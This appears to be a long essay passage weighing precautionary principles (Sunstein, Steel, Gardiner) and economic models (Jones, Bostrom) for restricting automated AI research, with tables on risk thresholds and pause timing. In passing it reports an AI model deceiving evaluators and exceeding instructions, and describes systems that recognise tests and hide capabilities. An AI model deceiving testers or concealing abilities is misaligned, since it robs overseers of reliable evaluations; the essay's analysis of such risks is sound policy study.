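| Loss aversion: a loss feels worse than missing an equal gain | People have control now and could lose it, while future medicines are only a gain they might miss | A country that leads in AI could lose its lead |
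| Belief in a benign nature: danger seems to come from human intervention | The world without advanced AI looks safe, although disease already kills millions | Little or no effect |
| Availability: a risk seems larger if examples come to mind easily | AI agents that break into websites make the news | People remember the Cold War arms race, and nobody remembers an AI catastrophe |
| Probability neglect: people react to how bad an outcome is and not to how likely it is | Extinction is so terrible that its probability hardly seems to matter | So is rule by a hostile state with superior AI |
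| System neglect: people overlook the side effects of a policy | Campaigners forget that a ban may move research elsewhere | Supporters of a race forget that the rival may speed up in response |

Overall, the habits probably push people towards restriction, mainly because of loss aversion and the belief that nature is benign. This doesn't make the danger less real. Asbestos dust was killing people even if Lucy Deane feared it for poor reasons.

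The table also suggests why the strong version has caused so much confusion about AI. Someone who worries about pesticides may never think about the people who would go hungry without them. In the AI debate, the dangers of acceleration and restriction both get plenty of attention, but from different people. A campaigner who wants to halt AI research and an official who wants to outrun a rival can each claim to be following the strong version. Sunstein describes a similar pattern in Europe and the United States, neither of which was more precautionary about everything. Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef and less cautious about mad cow disease.

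### Replies to the objection

The philosopher Steve Clarke turned the objection into a dilemma for anyone who uses the precautionary principle to restrict future technologies. In *Future Technologies, Dystopic Futures and the Precautionary Principle* (2005), which covers AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering, he argued that strong versions of the principle contradict themselves because they condemn the restrictions as well as the research. Weak versions, he argued, are consistent but don't require any restriction. He is right about the weak versions if "restriction" means a slowdown. He is right about the strong ones only if Sunstein's argument defeats all of them.

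Defenders can deny that the strong version applies to regulation. The Wingspread participants wrote about an "activity" and its "proponent", and a ban isn't an activity in the ordinary sense. On this reading premise 2 is false, and developers have to stop. But the rule then gives a clear answer only because it leaves out the harm a ban does. A regulator who kept a life-saving drug off the market would comply with it however many patients died. The participants also asked for an examination of all the alternatives, including no action, so they can't have meant officials to consider only the harm an activity might do.

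A more modest defence treats the principle as a counterweight. Companies have an incentive to count the benefits of their products, and officials tend to neglect dangers more than a few years away, so a rule that favours caution may bring decisions closer to the right balance. Sunstein accepts this for some cases, but objects that the people who would benefit from a product may be neglected too, such as poor people who might eat better if farmers could grow genetically modified crops. This is less of a problem for AI, because the companies that would profit from new medicines argue loudly on behalf of future patients. But the counterweight argument only supports adding some caution, and a government still has to work out how much.

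The best reply is that Sunstein chose a version that is very easy to refute. His strong version applies to any harm to health, safety or the environment, accepts almost any evidence, and calls for stringent controls. The Wingspread participants called only for "precautionary measures", which could be as light as a duty to report. More importantly, a principle can require more serious harm and better evidence. It may then apply to the danger of an activity but not to the danger of restricting it, which would remove the contradiction.

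Sunstein partly concedes this. He notes that someone might invoke precaution about climate change on the grounds that warming is far more dangerous than cutting emissions. He calls this a sensible refashioning of the principle, which fairly describes what Steel set out to do.

### Steel's test of proportionality

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Steel requires a precaution to be proportional, by which he means consistent and efficient. Consistency means that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass this test, a government should prefer the less costly.

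The consistency test only works once somebody has specified the harm, the evidence and the remedy. Suppose the rule is to restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. The rule applies to burning fossil fuels, because climate scientists can describe how warming might become catastrophic. A slowly rising carbon tax would cost money and eliminate some jobs, but nobody has described a plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe, so the rule supports the tax without also forbidding it. The rule would not allow an immediate ban on all fossil fuels, because cities would run out of food. It does not apply to the arsenic example, where no outcome is catastrophic, so the government would decide that case by ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

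For AI, let "catastrophe" mean the death of a large part of humanity or a permanent loss of control over its future. Delaying medicines could then lead to a great many deaths without counting as a catastrophe, so it can't make a restriction fail the consistency test. Some people will find this callous. Steel would answer that those deaths still count against a restriction when a government compares the restrictions that passed the test.

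The strong version also counts against **a unilateral halt**, because a halt might encourage a rival country to hurry its own automated AI research. Any argument that this research could plausibly end in catastrophe also applies to the rival's research. Whether a halt would make a rival hurry is an empirical question, but the strong version, applied consistently, needs only a plausible mechanism to forbid the halt.

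This makes the test too strict. Suppose automated research has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe in a careful country and a 10% chance in its less careful rival. If both continue and the two chances are independent, the total risk is 14.5%. Now suppose the careful country halts and the rival hurries to take advantage, which raises the rival's risk to 12%. The halt fails the test because it has contributed to a possible catastrophe, even though it has lowered the total risk from 14.5% to 12%. Steel could compare total risks instead, but he would then need probabilities, and the principle was supposed to help when there are none. A conditional restriction would avoid the problem, because it takes effect only if the rival stops too.

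**An evaluation gate** requires developers to pass an outside evaluation before they continue. It does much better, because a delay of weeks is less likely to give a rival the lead. Still, OpenAI said that a later pause, in September 2026, came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. The same month, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been deceptive in tests and had gone beyond its instructions. thezvi thought this left Anthropic, another American company, in a strong position. If every developer in the country had to pass the same gate, a careful company would no longer fall behind its domestic competitors, though it could still fall behind foreign ones.

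The gate's effect depends on how hard it is to pass. If developers have to show that a system is acceptably safe, some will succeed and the research will continue with interruptions. If they need the broad scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence demands, perhaps none will succeed for many years. The gate would then amount to a halt, and if only one country had it, it would fail the consistency test for the same reason. The burden of proof therefore affects fairness to developers and can also determine whether the measure is consistent.

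**Resilience measures** pass most easily. They don't slow anyone down, so they don't help a rival, and most would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend that governments make society better able to absorb harm from AI rather than limit who can develop it. Governments could, for example, improve computer security, collect incident reports and hire more technical experts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that strict limits on who may have AI would concentrate it in a few hands and make society more fragile.

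Resilience measures are also cheap, which creates a problem for efficiency. If a government chose the least costly precaution that passed the consistency test, it would always choose resilience, however little protection it gave. The comparison makes sense only between measures that reach the same level of safety. Suppose resilience removes 20% of the danger at a cost of 1 and an evaluation gate removes 60% at a cost of 10. A government content with a 20% reduction should choose resilience, and one that wants at least half of the danger removed should choose the gate. Governments still have to decide how much protection to aim for, as they do with the "cost-effective" measures in the Rio Declaration.

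Narayanan and Kapoor would favour fairly modest precautions against this danger, because they doubt that AI will suddenly exceed people's ability to control it. If they are right, better computer security and incident reports may be enough. But these measures would do little against a system that could defeat the improved defences.

### How plausible does a threat have to be?

Steel's test gives different results at different thresholds of evidence.

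| Evidence required | Does loss of control count? | Halt alone | Evaluation gate | Resilience measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare possibility | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fail |
| A plausible mechanism, with some evidence for it | Probably | Fails if a rival's lead also qualifies | Passes if delays are short | Pass |
| A demonstrated catastrophe | No | Not required | Not required | Not required |

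If a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to trigger the principle, it again forbids every option. Anyone can imagine a way for better computer security to end in disaster, perhaps by making people overconfident, and Manson showed how easily a critic can invent a competing catastrophe. If a government instead waits for a demonstrated catastrophe, it avoids the contradiction but is no longer taking precautions. Steel's proposal is useful only between these extremes, where a threat needs a mechanism that fits what scientists already know.

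Both of the main fears about AI fall somewhere in this middle range. Loss of control would require AI systems to speed up research, advance faster than people can test them, and then act against human wishes on a large scale. Anthropic's figures give some support to the first step, and the incidents at OpenAI show AI systems acting against instructions on a small scale, but nobody has seen the whole sequence. In the case of a rival, a halt would have to let the rival catch up, and the rival would then have to lose control of its AI or use it to dominate others. Nobody has seen that sequence either. An official who accepts one of these fears on thin evidence but demands strong evidence for the other can use Steel's test to justify almost any policy.

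The remedy is to set one standard of evidence for both fears before asking which measures meet it. If both fears qualify as plausible, Steel's version rules out a halt by one country and supports resilience measures and an evaluation gate that developers can realistically pass. If only loss of control qualifies, a halt is also consistent with the principle, and the choice between a halt and a gate depends on cost and on how much protection the government wants.

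## When is it reasonable to choose by the worst case?

Steel's test rules out precautions that the precautionary principle would itself prohibit. A government still has to choose among the rest by cost and level of protection, which is hard when nobody knows how likely the harm is. Stephen Gardiner designed his version of the principle for this situation. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and restricts it to choices where he thinks it is reasonable.

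Maximin needs restricting because it uses so little of what the chooser knows. Sunstein gives an example in which nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes:

| | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | −5 |
| Option B | 15 | −6 |

Maximin selects A because −5 is better than −6. It would still select A if B's best outcome were 15 million. The rule considers only which worst outcome is better, not how much better it is or how good the best outcomes are.

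Whether A is a sensible choice depends on what the numbers stand for. If they are dollars, most people would risk losing one more dollar for the chance of winning five more. If the chooser can survive a loss of 5 but not a loss of 6, A is much more attractive. (The numbers then have to measure something like money. On a scale that already measured how much each outcome matters, a gap of 1 couldn't turn out to be a matter of life and death.)

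### Four conditions

The political philosopher John Rawls had already described when maximin is reasonable in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their position in it. He argued that they would prefer his principles to utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest overall welfare and might leave some people in misery to achieve it. This argument relied on maximin, but Rawls considered it an unusual rule, suited only to special circumstances. He listed three features of those circumstances and thought the case for maximin was clearest when all three were present to the highest degree.

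Gardiner carried these features over to environmental policy in 2006 and added a requirement that the threats be realistic. His *Rawlsian core precautionary principle* tells people to choose by the worst case when four conditions hold:

1. **No reliable probabilities.** The chooser can't say how likely the outcomes are, or can only guess.
2. **Little to gain.** She cares little for anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
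3. **Unacceptable outcomes.** The options that maximin rejects could end in something she cannot accept.
4. **Realistic threats.** She considers only credible outcomes.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two offers. Under option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. Under option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, and almost everyone would agree. You have no idea of the chances, you care little about the extra $50 compared with your life, and you could accept a slap on the wrist but not being shot. The threat of being shot is also realistic, as long as the person making the offers has a gun.

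Small changes to the story undo the conclusion. Suppose you learn that A has a one-in-ten-million chance of a bullet and otherwise pays $100, while B will almost certainly get you slapped. A now looks better, because you have reliable probabilities. Or suppose you will die without a medicine that costs $100. You then care a lot about the extra $50, and B no longer guarantees an acceptable outcome.

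The threat must also be realistic, which excludes invented catastrophes like Manson's, but this condition fits awkwardly with the lack of reliable probabilities. A chooser who calls one threat credible and dismisses another seems to be judging how likely they are, which she supposedly can't do. Resnik offers a partial way out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judges a hypothesis's plausibility by the scientific arguments for it, such as whether it fits existing knowledge and whether anything similar has happened before. A threat can pass this test even if people think it almost certainly won't happen. But someone who dismisses an implausible threat still treats its probability as close enough to zero to ignore. The chooser therefore has to know enough to rule out some threats without being able to assign probabilities to the rest.

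### Why Gardiner thinks climate change qualifies

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, and his main one is climate change. In 2006 he argued that the complexity of the climate system makes the size, timing and distribution of the damage uncertain, that the damage may be catastrophic, and that the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions.

Gardiner was more guarded later, in *Ethics and climate change* (2010), where he acknowledges that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific authority on climate change, assigns probabilities to many of its projections. But most of these probabilities rest on expert judgment, so someone who distrusts such judgments may still regard the probabilities as unknown. He also calls the claim that we care little for the gains "more contentious" than the others.

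One attraction of Gardiner's principle is that people can use it to identify what they disagree about. An economist who opposes deep emissions cuts, for example, can accept the principle but argue that the cuts would sacrifice too much for its second condition to hold.

Sunstein remarks that two other examples now look out of date. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops also met the conditions, and in 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster recommended worst-case reasoning about nuclear power, assuming that the alternatives offered equally good best outcomes. Two examples can't refute a principle, but they show how easily people overrate a new danger or underrate what they would give up by avoiding it, such as the cheap food that genetically modified crops promised to people who badly needed it.

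### Does the principle apply only when precaution costs nothing?

Sunstein takes the conditions seriously but discusses several objections to them, including that they make the principle trivial. If people could remove a possible catastrophe for $1, of course they should pay. If two options have equally good best outcomes and one has a far worse worst outcome, people don't need a special principle to reject that one. Governments rarely face such easy choices. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst climate scenarios would make energy much more expensive and probably increase unemployment and poverty, and that eliminating every worst case in a pandemic might mean keeping people at home indefinitely.

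Gardiner answers that losing a large sum of money can still matter little, because the importance of a loss depends on how much people should care about it, not on its dollar value. He asks us to imagine that the world could avoid catastrophic climate change, and guarantee everyone a decent quality of life, by accumulating luxury goods two years later than it otherwise would. Those goods might be worth an enormous amount in dollars, but getting them two years late would hardly matter next to a catastrophe.

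This is a good reply to the charge of triviality, since the imagined choice is expensive and important. It does less to show that climate change meets the condition, because it assumes that everyone is sure of a decent life and that only luxuries are at stake, whereas Sunstein worries about people who would lose their jobs or couldn't pay for heating.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred offers another reading of the condition, based on incommensurability, in which some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain could outweigh them. On this reading, the gains don't have to be small. A chooser could ordinarily care about them very much and still refuse to weigh them against the end of civilization.

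Aldred's reading makes the principle apply to many more real decisions, but also makes it much more demanding. If nothing can outweigh an outcome, a government has to give up any amount of benefit to avoid it, provided that the threat is realistic and has no reliable probability. Somebody has to decide which outcomes belong in this category, and campaigners will want to include the ones they fear. Precaution still faces some formal objections when values can't be compared. Earlier proofs showed that some precautionary rules conflict with other principles of rational choice, and the philosopher Rush Stewart (2025) extends them to these cases in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

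Another of Sunstein's examples shows that dropping the second condition altogether would be worse. In it, a society faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 possible catastrophes, none with a known probability. It also faces as many lesser hazards, which range from bad to extremely bad and have known probabilities of between 1% and 90%. It can eliminate any of these dangers, but eliminating each one is expensive. If the society follows maximin, it spends its money on the possible catastrophes first. After dealing with one of them, it may have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening, and it could become very poor without making itself much safer.

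The second condition would stop this only if the society applied it to its whole list. Suppose the society has a budget of 100 and each catastrophe costs 10 to prevent. Officials who consider one catastrophe at a time might call each 10 a small expense, and after ten such decisions they would have spent the whole budget. Gardiner's principle is therefore safer when applied to a whole budget than to one threat at a time.

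### Is it just extreme fear of risk?

In the 1970s, economists raised a different objection to Rawls. They argued that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin, giving up even the largest gain to avoid even the smallest chance of a worse outcome. Sunstein illustrates the objection with two options. One almost guarantees great wealth and welfare but carries a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The other carries a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second, which seems mad.

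Sunstein rejects the objection to maximin because it relies on probabilities. It shows that maximin is a bad rule for someone who knows the chance of disaster is one in a million, a case Gardiner's principle doesn't cover, but not for someone who has no idea what the chance is. He concedes that the objection has some force when people know a range. If they know the probability of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would still require them to give up almost anything to avoid it.

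On this answer, maximin is justified only when the probabilities are unknown. If scientists worked out the chance of a catastrophe, there would no longer be a reason to choose by the worst case, even if the catastrophe would be just as terrible. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this is the wrong foundation. It concludes that precaution is better justified by giving worse outcomes more weight, even when the probabilities are known, than by pessimism about unknown probabilities.

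*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) shows how giving extra weight to worse outcomes could work. Suppose a student values success as a musician at 10, success as a lawyer at 1 and failure in either career at 0. She has a 10% chance of succeeding in music and a 99% chance of succeeding in law. Music has slightly higher expected utility, at 1 compared with 0.99 for law. A cautious student might instead weight each success by the square of its probability. Music is then worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and law is worth 0.9801 × 1 = 0.9801, so she should study law. But if she valued success in music at more than about 98, she should study music. Under maximin, if failing in music were worse than failing in law, she should study law however much she valued success in music.

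Buchak argues that when a policy affects people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Future generations are the obvious example, so she would accept very costly limits on human activity to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster. Her rule often leads to the same policies as strong precaution, but it still takes their costs into account. It also requires at least rough probabilities, so it can't simply replace Gardiner's principle where there are none.

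### How often are probabilities really unknown?

Some economists deny that any such situation exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Someone willing to pay up to $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if it rains acts as if the chance of rain were about 30%. A government that allows or bans a technology also reveals something about the probabilities it has in mind.

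Sunstein replies that such a number describes the chooser and may have no basis in the world. His two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers also reveal probabilities, but nobody would set policy by them. Or suppose an urn holds 250 balls in an unknown mix of blue and green, and you win $1,000 if you draw blue and lose $1,000 if you draw green. If you agree to draw, you are acting as if at least half the balls were blue, but you still don't know the mix. Sunstein thinks the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years may be equally obscure. An expert who says 10% and one who says 60% can each bet consistently, even if neither has evidence for the figure.

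One traditional remedy is to treat all the outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the probabilities do depend on how the outcomes are divided. If the possible outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is one half. Splitting "no catastrophe" into "modest benefits" and "great benefits" lowers that chance to a third without any new evidence.

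The more serious difficulty is that complete uncertainty is rare. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, points out that generals have some grounds for judging which strategies will probably succeed, even though war is full of surprises. Most decisions involve a similar mixture of knowledge and uncertainty. Clarke accepts that Gardiner's principle avoids the contradictions of the strong version, but objects that it covers far fewer cases than supporters of strong precaution want. Sunstein agrees that complete uncertainty is rare, but adds that exotic cases do occur, including some we face now.

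When officials know a range of probabilities, they can often manage without maximin. If a regulation costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting even if the benefits are at the bottom of the range. The same reasoning applies to catastrophes. In the earlier example, the safe option is worth 7 or 6 and the dangerous one is worth 15 or −1,000, so the two have the same expected utility when the probability of the bad scenario is about 0.79%. If officials know that this probability is between 1% and 5%, the safe option is better throughout the range and they don't need a special principle. If they know only that it is between 0.1% and 5%, the better option depends on where in the range it is, and they need something like Gardiner's principle to decide.

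Complete uncertainty is rare, but choosing by the worst case can be reasonable without it. The probabilities only have to be too uncertain to settle the choice. This happens more often when the worst outcome is extremely bad, because even a very small probability of it can then change which option is best, and very small probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

### Where this leaves maximin

Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense for a regulator when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the two don't differ hugely in what people could gain, and following maximin doesn't bring extremely significant losses. He doesn't claim to prove that rationality requires or forbids maximin. His conditions are close to Gardiner's, but he treats them as a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. Officials therefore need to know roughly how much worse one outcome is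 than another, whereas to apply maximin itself they would only need to know which is worst.

The comparison can also favour taking the risk. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best, and at worst a net loss of $10 million, compared with banning it. A regulator following maximin would ban the technology. Sunstein would allow it if the country could easily absorb the loss, and in such a case would even use *maximax*, which selects the option with the best possible outcome.

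He concludes, more cautiously, that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He isn't much troubled if we end up taking too many. That is hard to reconcile with his own example of the society that spent everything on possible catastrophes, because a government can tolerate one unnecessary precaution but not a hundred.

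In *There is no core to precaution*, the philosopher Mariam Thalos (2009) doubts that any such rule captures what precaution is. Gardiner claims that his principle matches our intuitions about the central cases and lies between the weak and strong versions. Thalos thinks a handful of practices from navigation match those intuitions better. Each practice suits a different stage, from first meeting a problem to resolving it, and they can't be ranked by strength. A ship's captain in fog might post a lookout, slow down and keep well away from the rocks, and only the last of these looks much like choosing the least bad worst case.

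Thalos's point is a stronger objection to calling Gardiner's principle "core" than to the principle itself. Reporting duties, for example, are a precaution that the principle doesn't explain, since their main purpose is to find out more. But Gardiner can accept that other precautions are reasonable and still be right about what to do when his four conditions hold.

### The guaranteed minimum has to be tolerable

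Gardiner's principle also requires the worst outcome of the cautious option to be tolerable, because people can be content with a guaranteed minimum only if they could live with it. Rawls thought his principles of justice met this requirement, because even the worst-off position in a society that followed them would be acceptable. Most people seem to value such a minimum. In experiments by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer on how to share out goods, most participants chose the highest average welfare that kept everyone above a decent minimum, over both Rawls's rule and the highest average alone.

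*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) argues that climate policy fails this requirement. The paper responds to the philosopher Henry Shue, who applies Rawls's reasoning to a choice between ambitious and unambitious cuts in emissions. Shue assumes that governments can make ambitious cuts in a way that everyone affected could accept. The paper replies that nobody knows in enough detail how to run the whole world without fossil fuels. For example, producers currently use natural gas to make ammonia for fertilizer, which feeds much of the world. If governments got the change badly wrong, billions of poor people could lose the energy and economic growth they depend on. Rawls could define one option in his thought experiment as safe, which a government can't do.

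Their argument is strongest against a rapid worldwide change made before replacements exist. It is weaker against slower measures, such as the gradually rising carbon tax that passed Steel's test, and those measures may still prevent some of the worst outcomes. But slower measures leave a greater risk of catastrophic warming, and if that risk remains realistic, they don't guarantee a tolerable minimum either.

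Maximin on its own doesn't require any option to guarantee an outcome that people could accept. If one option could kill up to a million people and the other up to two million, maximin selects the first. Gardiner's principle does have this requirement, so it doesn't apply to that choice.

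## Does AI acceleration meet Gardiner's conditions?

Gardiner would have a government choose the option with the least bad worst case only if four conditions hold. For automated AI research, three of them mainly concern the danger of continuing: that no one can say how likely a catastrophe is, that it would be unacceptable, and that it is realistic. The other condition, that people care little for what they would give up, depends on the restriction, because they would give up far less under a one-year pause than under a permanent ban.

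### How far the estimates diverge

Informed people put the chance of an AI catastrophe almost anywhere from a few percent to near certainty. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) reports a survey of thousands of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2024. The median researcher gave a 5% to 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, depending on the question's wording. The average was between 15% and 20%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

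In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström gives a higher estimate, judging the current risk to be well into double-digit percentages, although he also writes that nobody has reliable estimates of the risk from releasing a new AI model. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the top of the range, regarding doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

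Some of this disagreement arises because the estimates answer different questions. Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume that somebody builds superintelligence. But most of the disagreement would probably remain if everyone answered the same question, because the estimates rest on so little evidence. There are no past superintelligences to count in the way an insurer counts past house fires.

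Häggström gives two reasons why safety tests don't fill the gap. No finite set of tests can cover every situation an AI system will face after its release, and a system that recognizes a test may hide what it can do. To trust the results, evaluators would already have to know that the system isn't deceiving them, which is part of what they wanted to find out. Häggström's conclusion that testing is, strictly speaking, useless goes too far, because a failed test still reveals a danger, though a pass is much less informative.

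Bostrom's model of safety testing shows how hard it is to turn test results into a probability. He supposes that the true risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, treats these as equally likely, and assumes that a system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. The average risk is then 50% before any test and about 20% after the system passes one. Both numbers depend on the seven values he started with. Bostrom makes this starting assumption to keep the model manageable, not to estimate the real risk, but a regulator who needed an estimate would also have to choose starting probabilities.

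The chance that AI progress becomes self-sustaining is no easier to estimate. It depends on *r*, the size of each further gain in AI ability relative to the one before. The gains add up to 5 times the first one if *r* is 0.8 and to 10 times if it is 0.9, so two forecasters who nearly agree about *r* could expect very different amounts of progress. Häggström thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion has become better grounded in evidence over the last few years, but he considers its speed uncertain. An explosion also can't begin until AI systems are better AI researchers than people are.

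All this falls somewhere between real uncertainty and a broad range of probabilities. Hardly any of these people would put the risk at one in a billion, so a government knows something about it. But the range only records people's guesses, and the true risk could lie outside it. As we saw in the last section, it is more useful to ask whether the probabilities are good enough to settle the choice.

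For that, a government needs to know how much a restriction would lower the risk, which none of these estimates shows. Suppose the risk is 10% if automated research continues. A restriction that lowers it to 2% is worth much more than one that lowers it to 9%. A restriction could even raise the risk. Bostrom points out that a pause might move research to less scrupulous developers, or that chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when it ends.

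The first condition therefore holds. It would not hold for someone who shared Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty, but that person wouldn't need a special principle to choose restriction.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, because five minutes matter so little. AI's possible benefits are enormous, so Gardiner's second condition is harder to meet for AI than for the taxi ride.

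In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates how much danger such benefits could justify. His first of two models supposes that each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Whether another year is worthwhile depends on how much people value their lives. By American estimates, people value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year on average, a ratio of roughly 6. In the model, they should use the AI as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the extinction risk. That is 10 ÷ 1 = 10, so another year is worthwhile.

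Americans should therefore start using the AI, then stop once they are so rich that a year of life is worth 10 times their annual consumption. If the extinction risk were 2% a year, the limit would be 5 times their consumption, and they shouldn't start at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Nobody knows the real risk, and doubling the assumed one can change the best policy from using the AI for decades to never using it.

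How soon people should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Economists describe this with a number, *γ*, called the curvature of utility. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

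The case where γ is 2 is close to what Gardiner has in mind. If being dead has a value of 0 and an average American's life today has a value of 6, doubling consumption raises the value of that life to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Someone with these preferences could gain at most 1 from becoming richer but would lose 6 by dying.

In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. AI raises growth to 10% or immediately makes consumption infinite, and may also double lifespans to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

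| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For someone whose life would otherwise stay at 6, a gamble between 7 and death is worth taking if the chance of death is less than one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would bring half of the gain anyway, once Jones has discounted later years, so the limit is half as high, or 7.1%.

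Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. Jones says longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern how long people live.

Giving more weight to the future can make society more cautious or much less cautious. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because more future is at stake. If AI doubles lifespans, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones explains this with a world where the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, so a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

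Many people will find that conclusion absurd. One reason, as Jones points out, is that his models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. People who think the first is worse should accept less risk than his table allows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström quotes, would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI, partly because he hopes AI would protect us from other dangers.

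The table also shows why the survey of AI researchers can't settle whether to adopt the AI: two societies could believe the same survey and still have reason to choose differently. With γ at 2, a society that expects only faster growth should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. The median estimates of 5% and 10% are both above that, so it should reject the AI. A society that also expects lifespans to double should accept a risk of up to 29%, which is above even the average estimates, so it should adopt the AI.

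An AI system that could double our lifespans would have to be extremely capable, and Jones notes that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten our existence. A critic who counts centuries of extra life as an expected benefit therefore can't consistently dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

### Gains lost and gains delayed

In Jones's second model, a society that rejects AI never gets its benefits. A society that restricted only automated AI research would lose much less. Doctors could keep using existing AI systems, and people could continue AI research at a slower pace, so many of the benefits would still arrive, but later.

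Bostrom's paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but might have 1,400 if superintelligence cured aging. If the choice were now or never, going ahead would lengthen their lives on average as long as the risk of extinction was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, a risk of up to one third would be worth taking.

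The recommendations become much more cautious when people can wait for safer AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, these are the best delays if safety research reduces the risk by a tenth of its current level each year:

| Risk at the start | Future years count fully | 3% annual discount | 3% discount, and life with superintelligence is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
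| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

Someone who would accept a 50% risk if the choice were now or never should still wait for years if waiting makes AI safer. If safety research achieves nothing, there is much less reason to wait, and in the first column people should go ahead at once even at an 80% risk.

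But the model overstates the harm of short delays. Because people have 40 years left on average, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. He also writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The real death rate is lower because most people alive today are still fairly young, and it will rise as they age. The assumption therefore distorts the estimated harm of a one-year delay more than that of a forty-year delay.

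The correction makes a brief pause easier to justify. If the risk is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile in Bostrom's model only if it lowers the risk to about 18%. With the real death rate, lowering it to about 19.5% is enough. Jones's equations give a similar answer, although he doesn't use them for this. With γ at 2, 10% growth and doubled lifespans, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to about 9.5%. A permanent ban would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 29%. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a blog post that extends Jones's model to pauses, was corrected in August 2025 because some of its results came from faulty code. The corrected version finds that pausing is best in some cases.

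Häggström's *Full speed ahead* describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. This is a little unfair, since Bostrom considers only people already alive, leaves future generations to later work, and says his analysis does not by itself imply particular policies. But leaving out future generations removes one of the main reasons for caution, so the delays in his analysis are better read as what existing people might want for themselves than as what a government should do.

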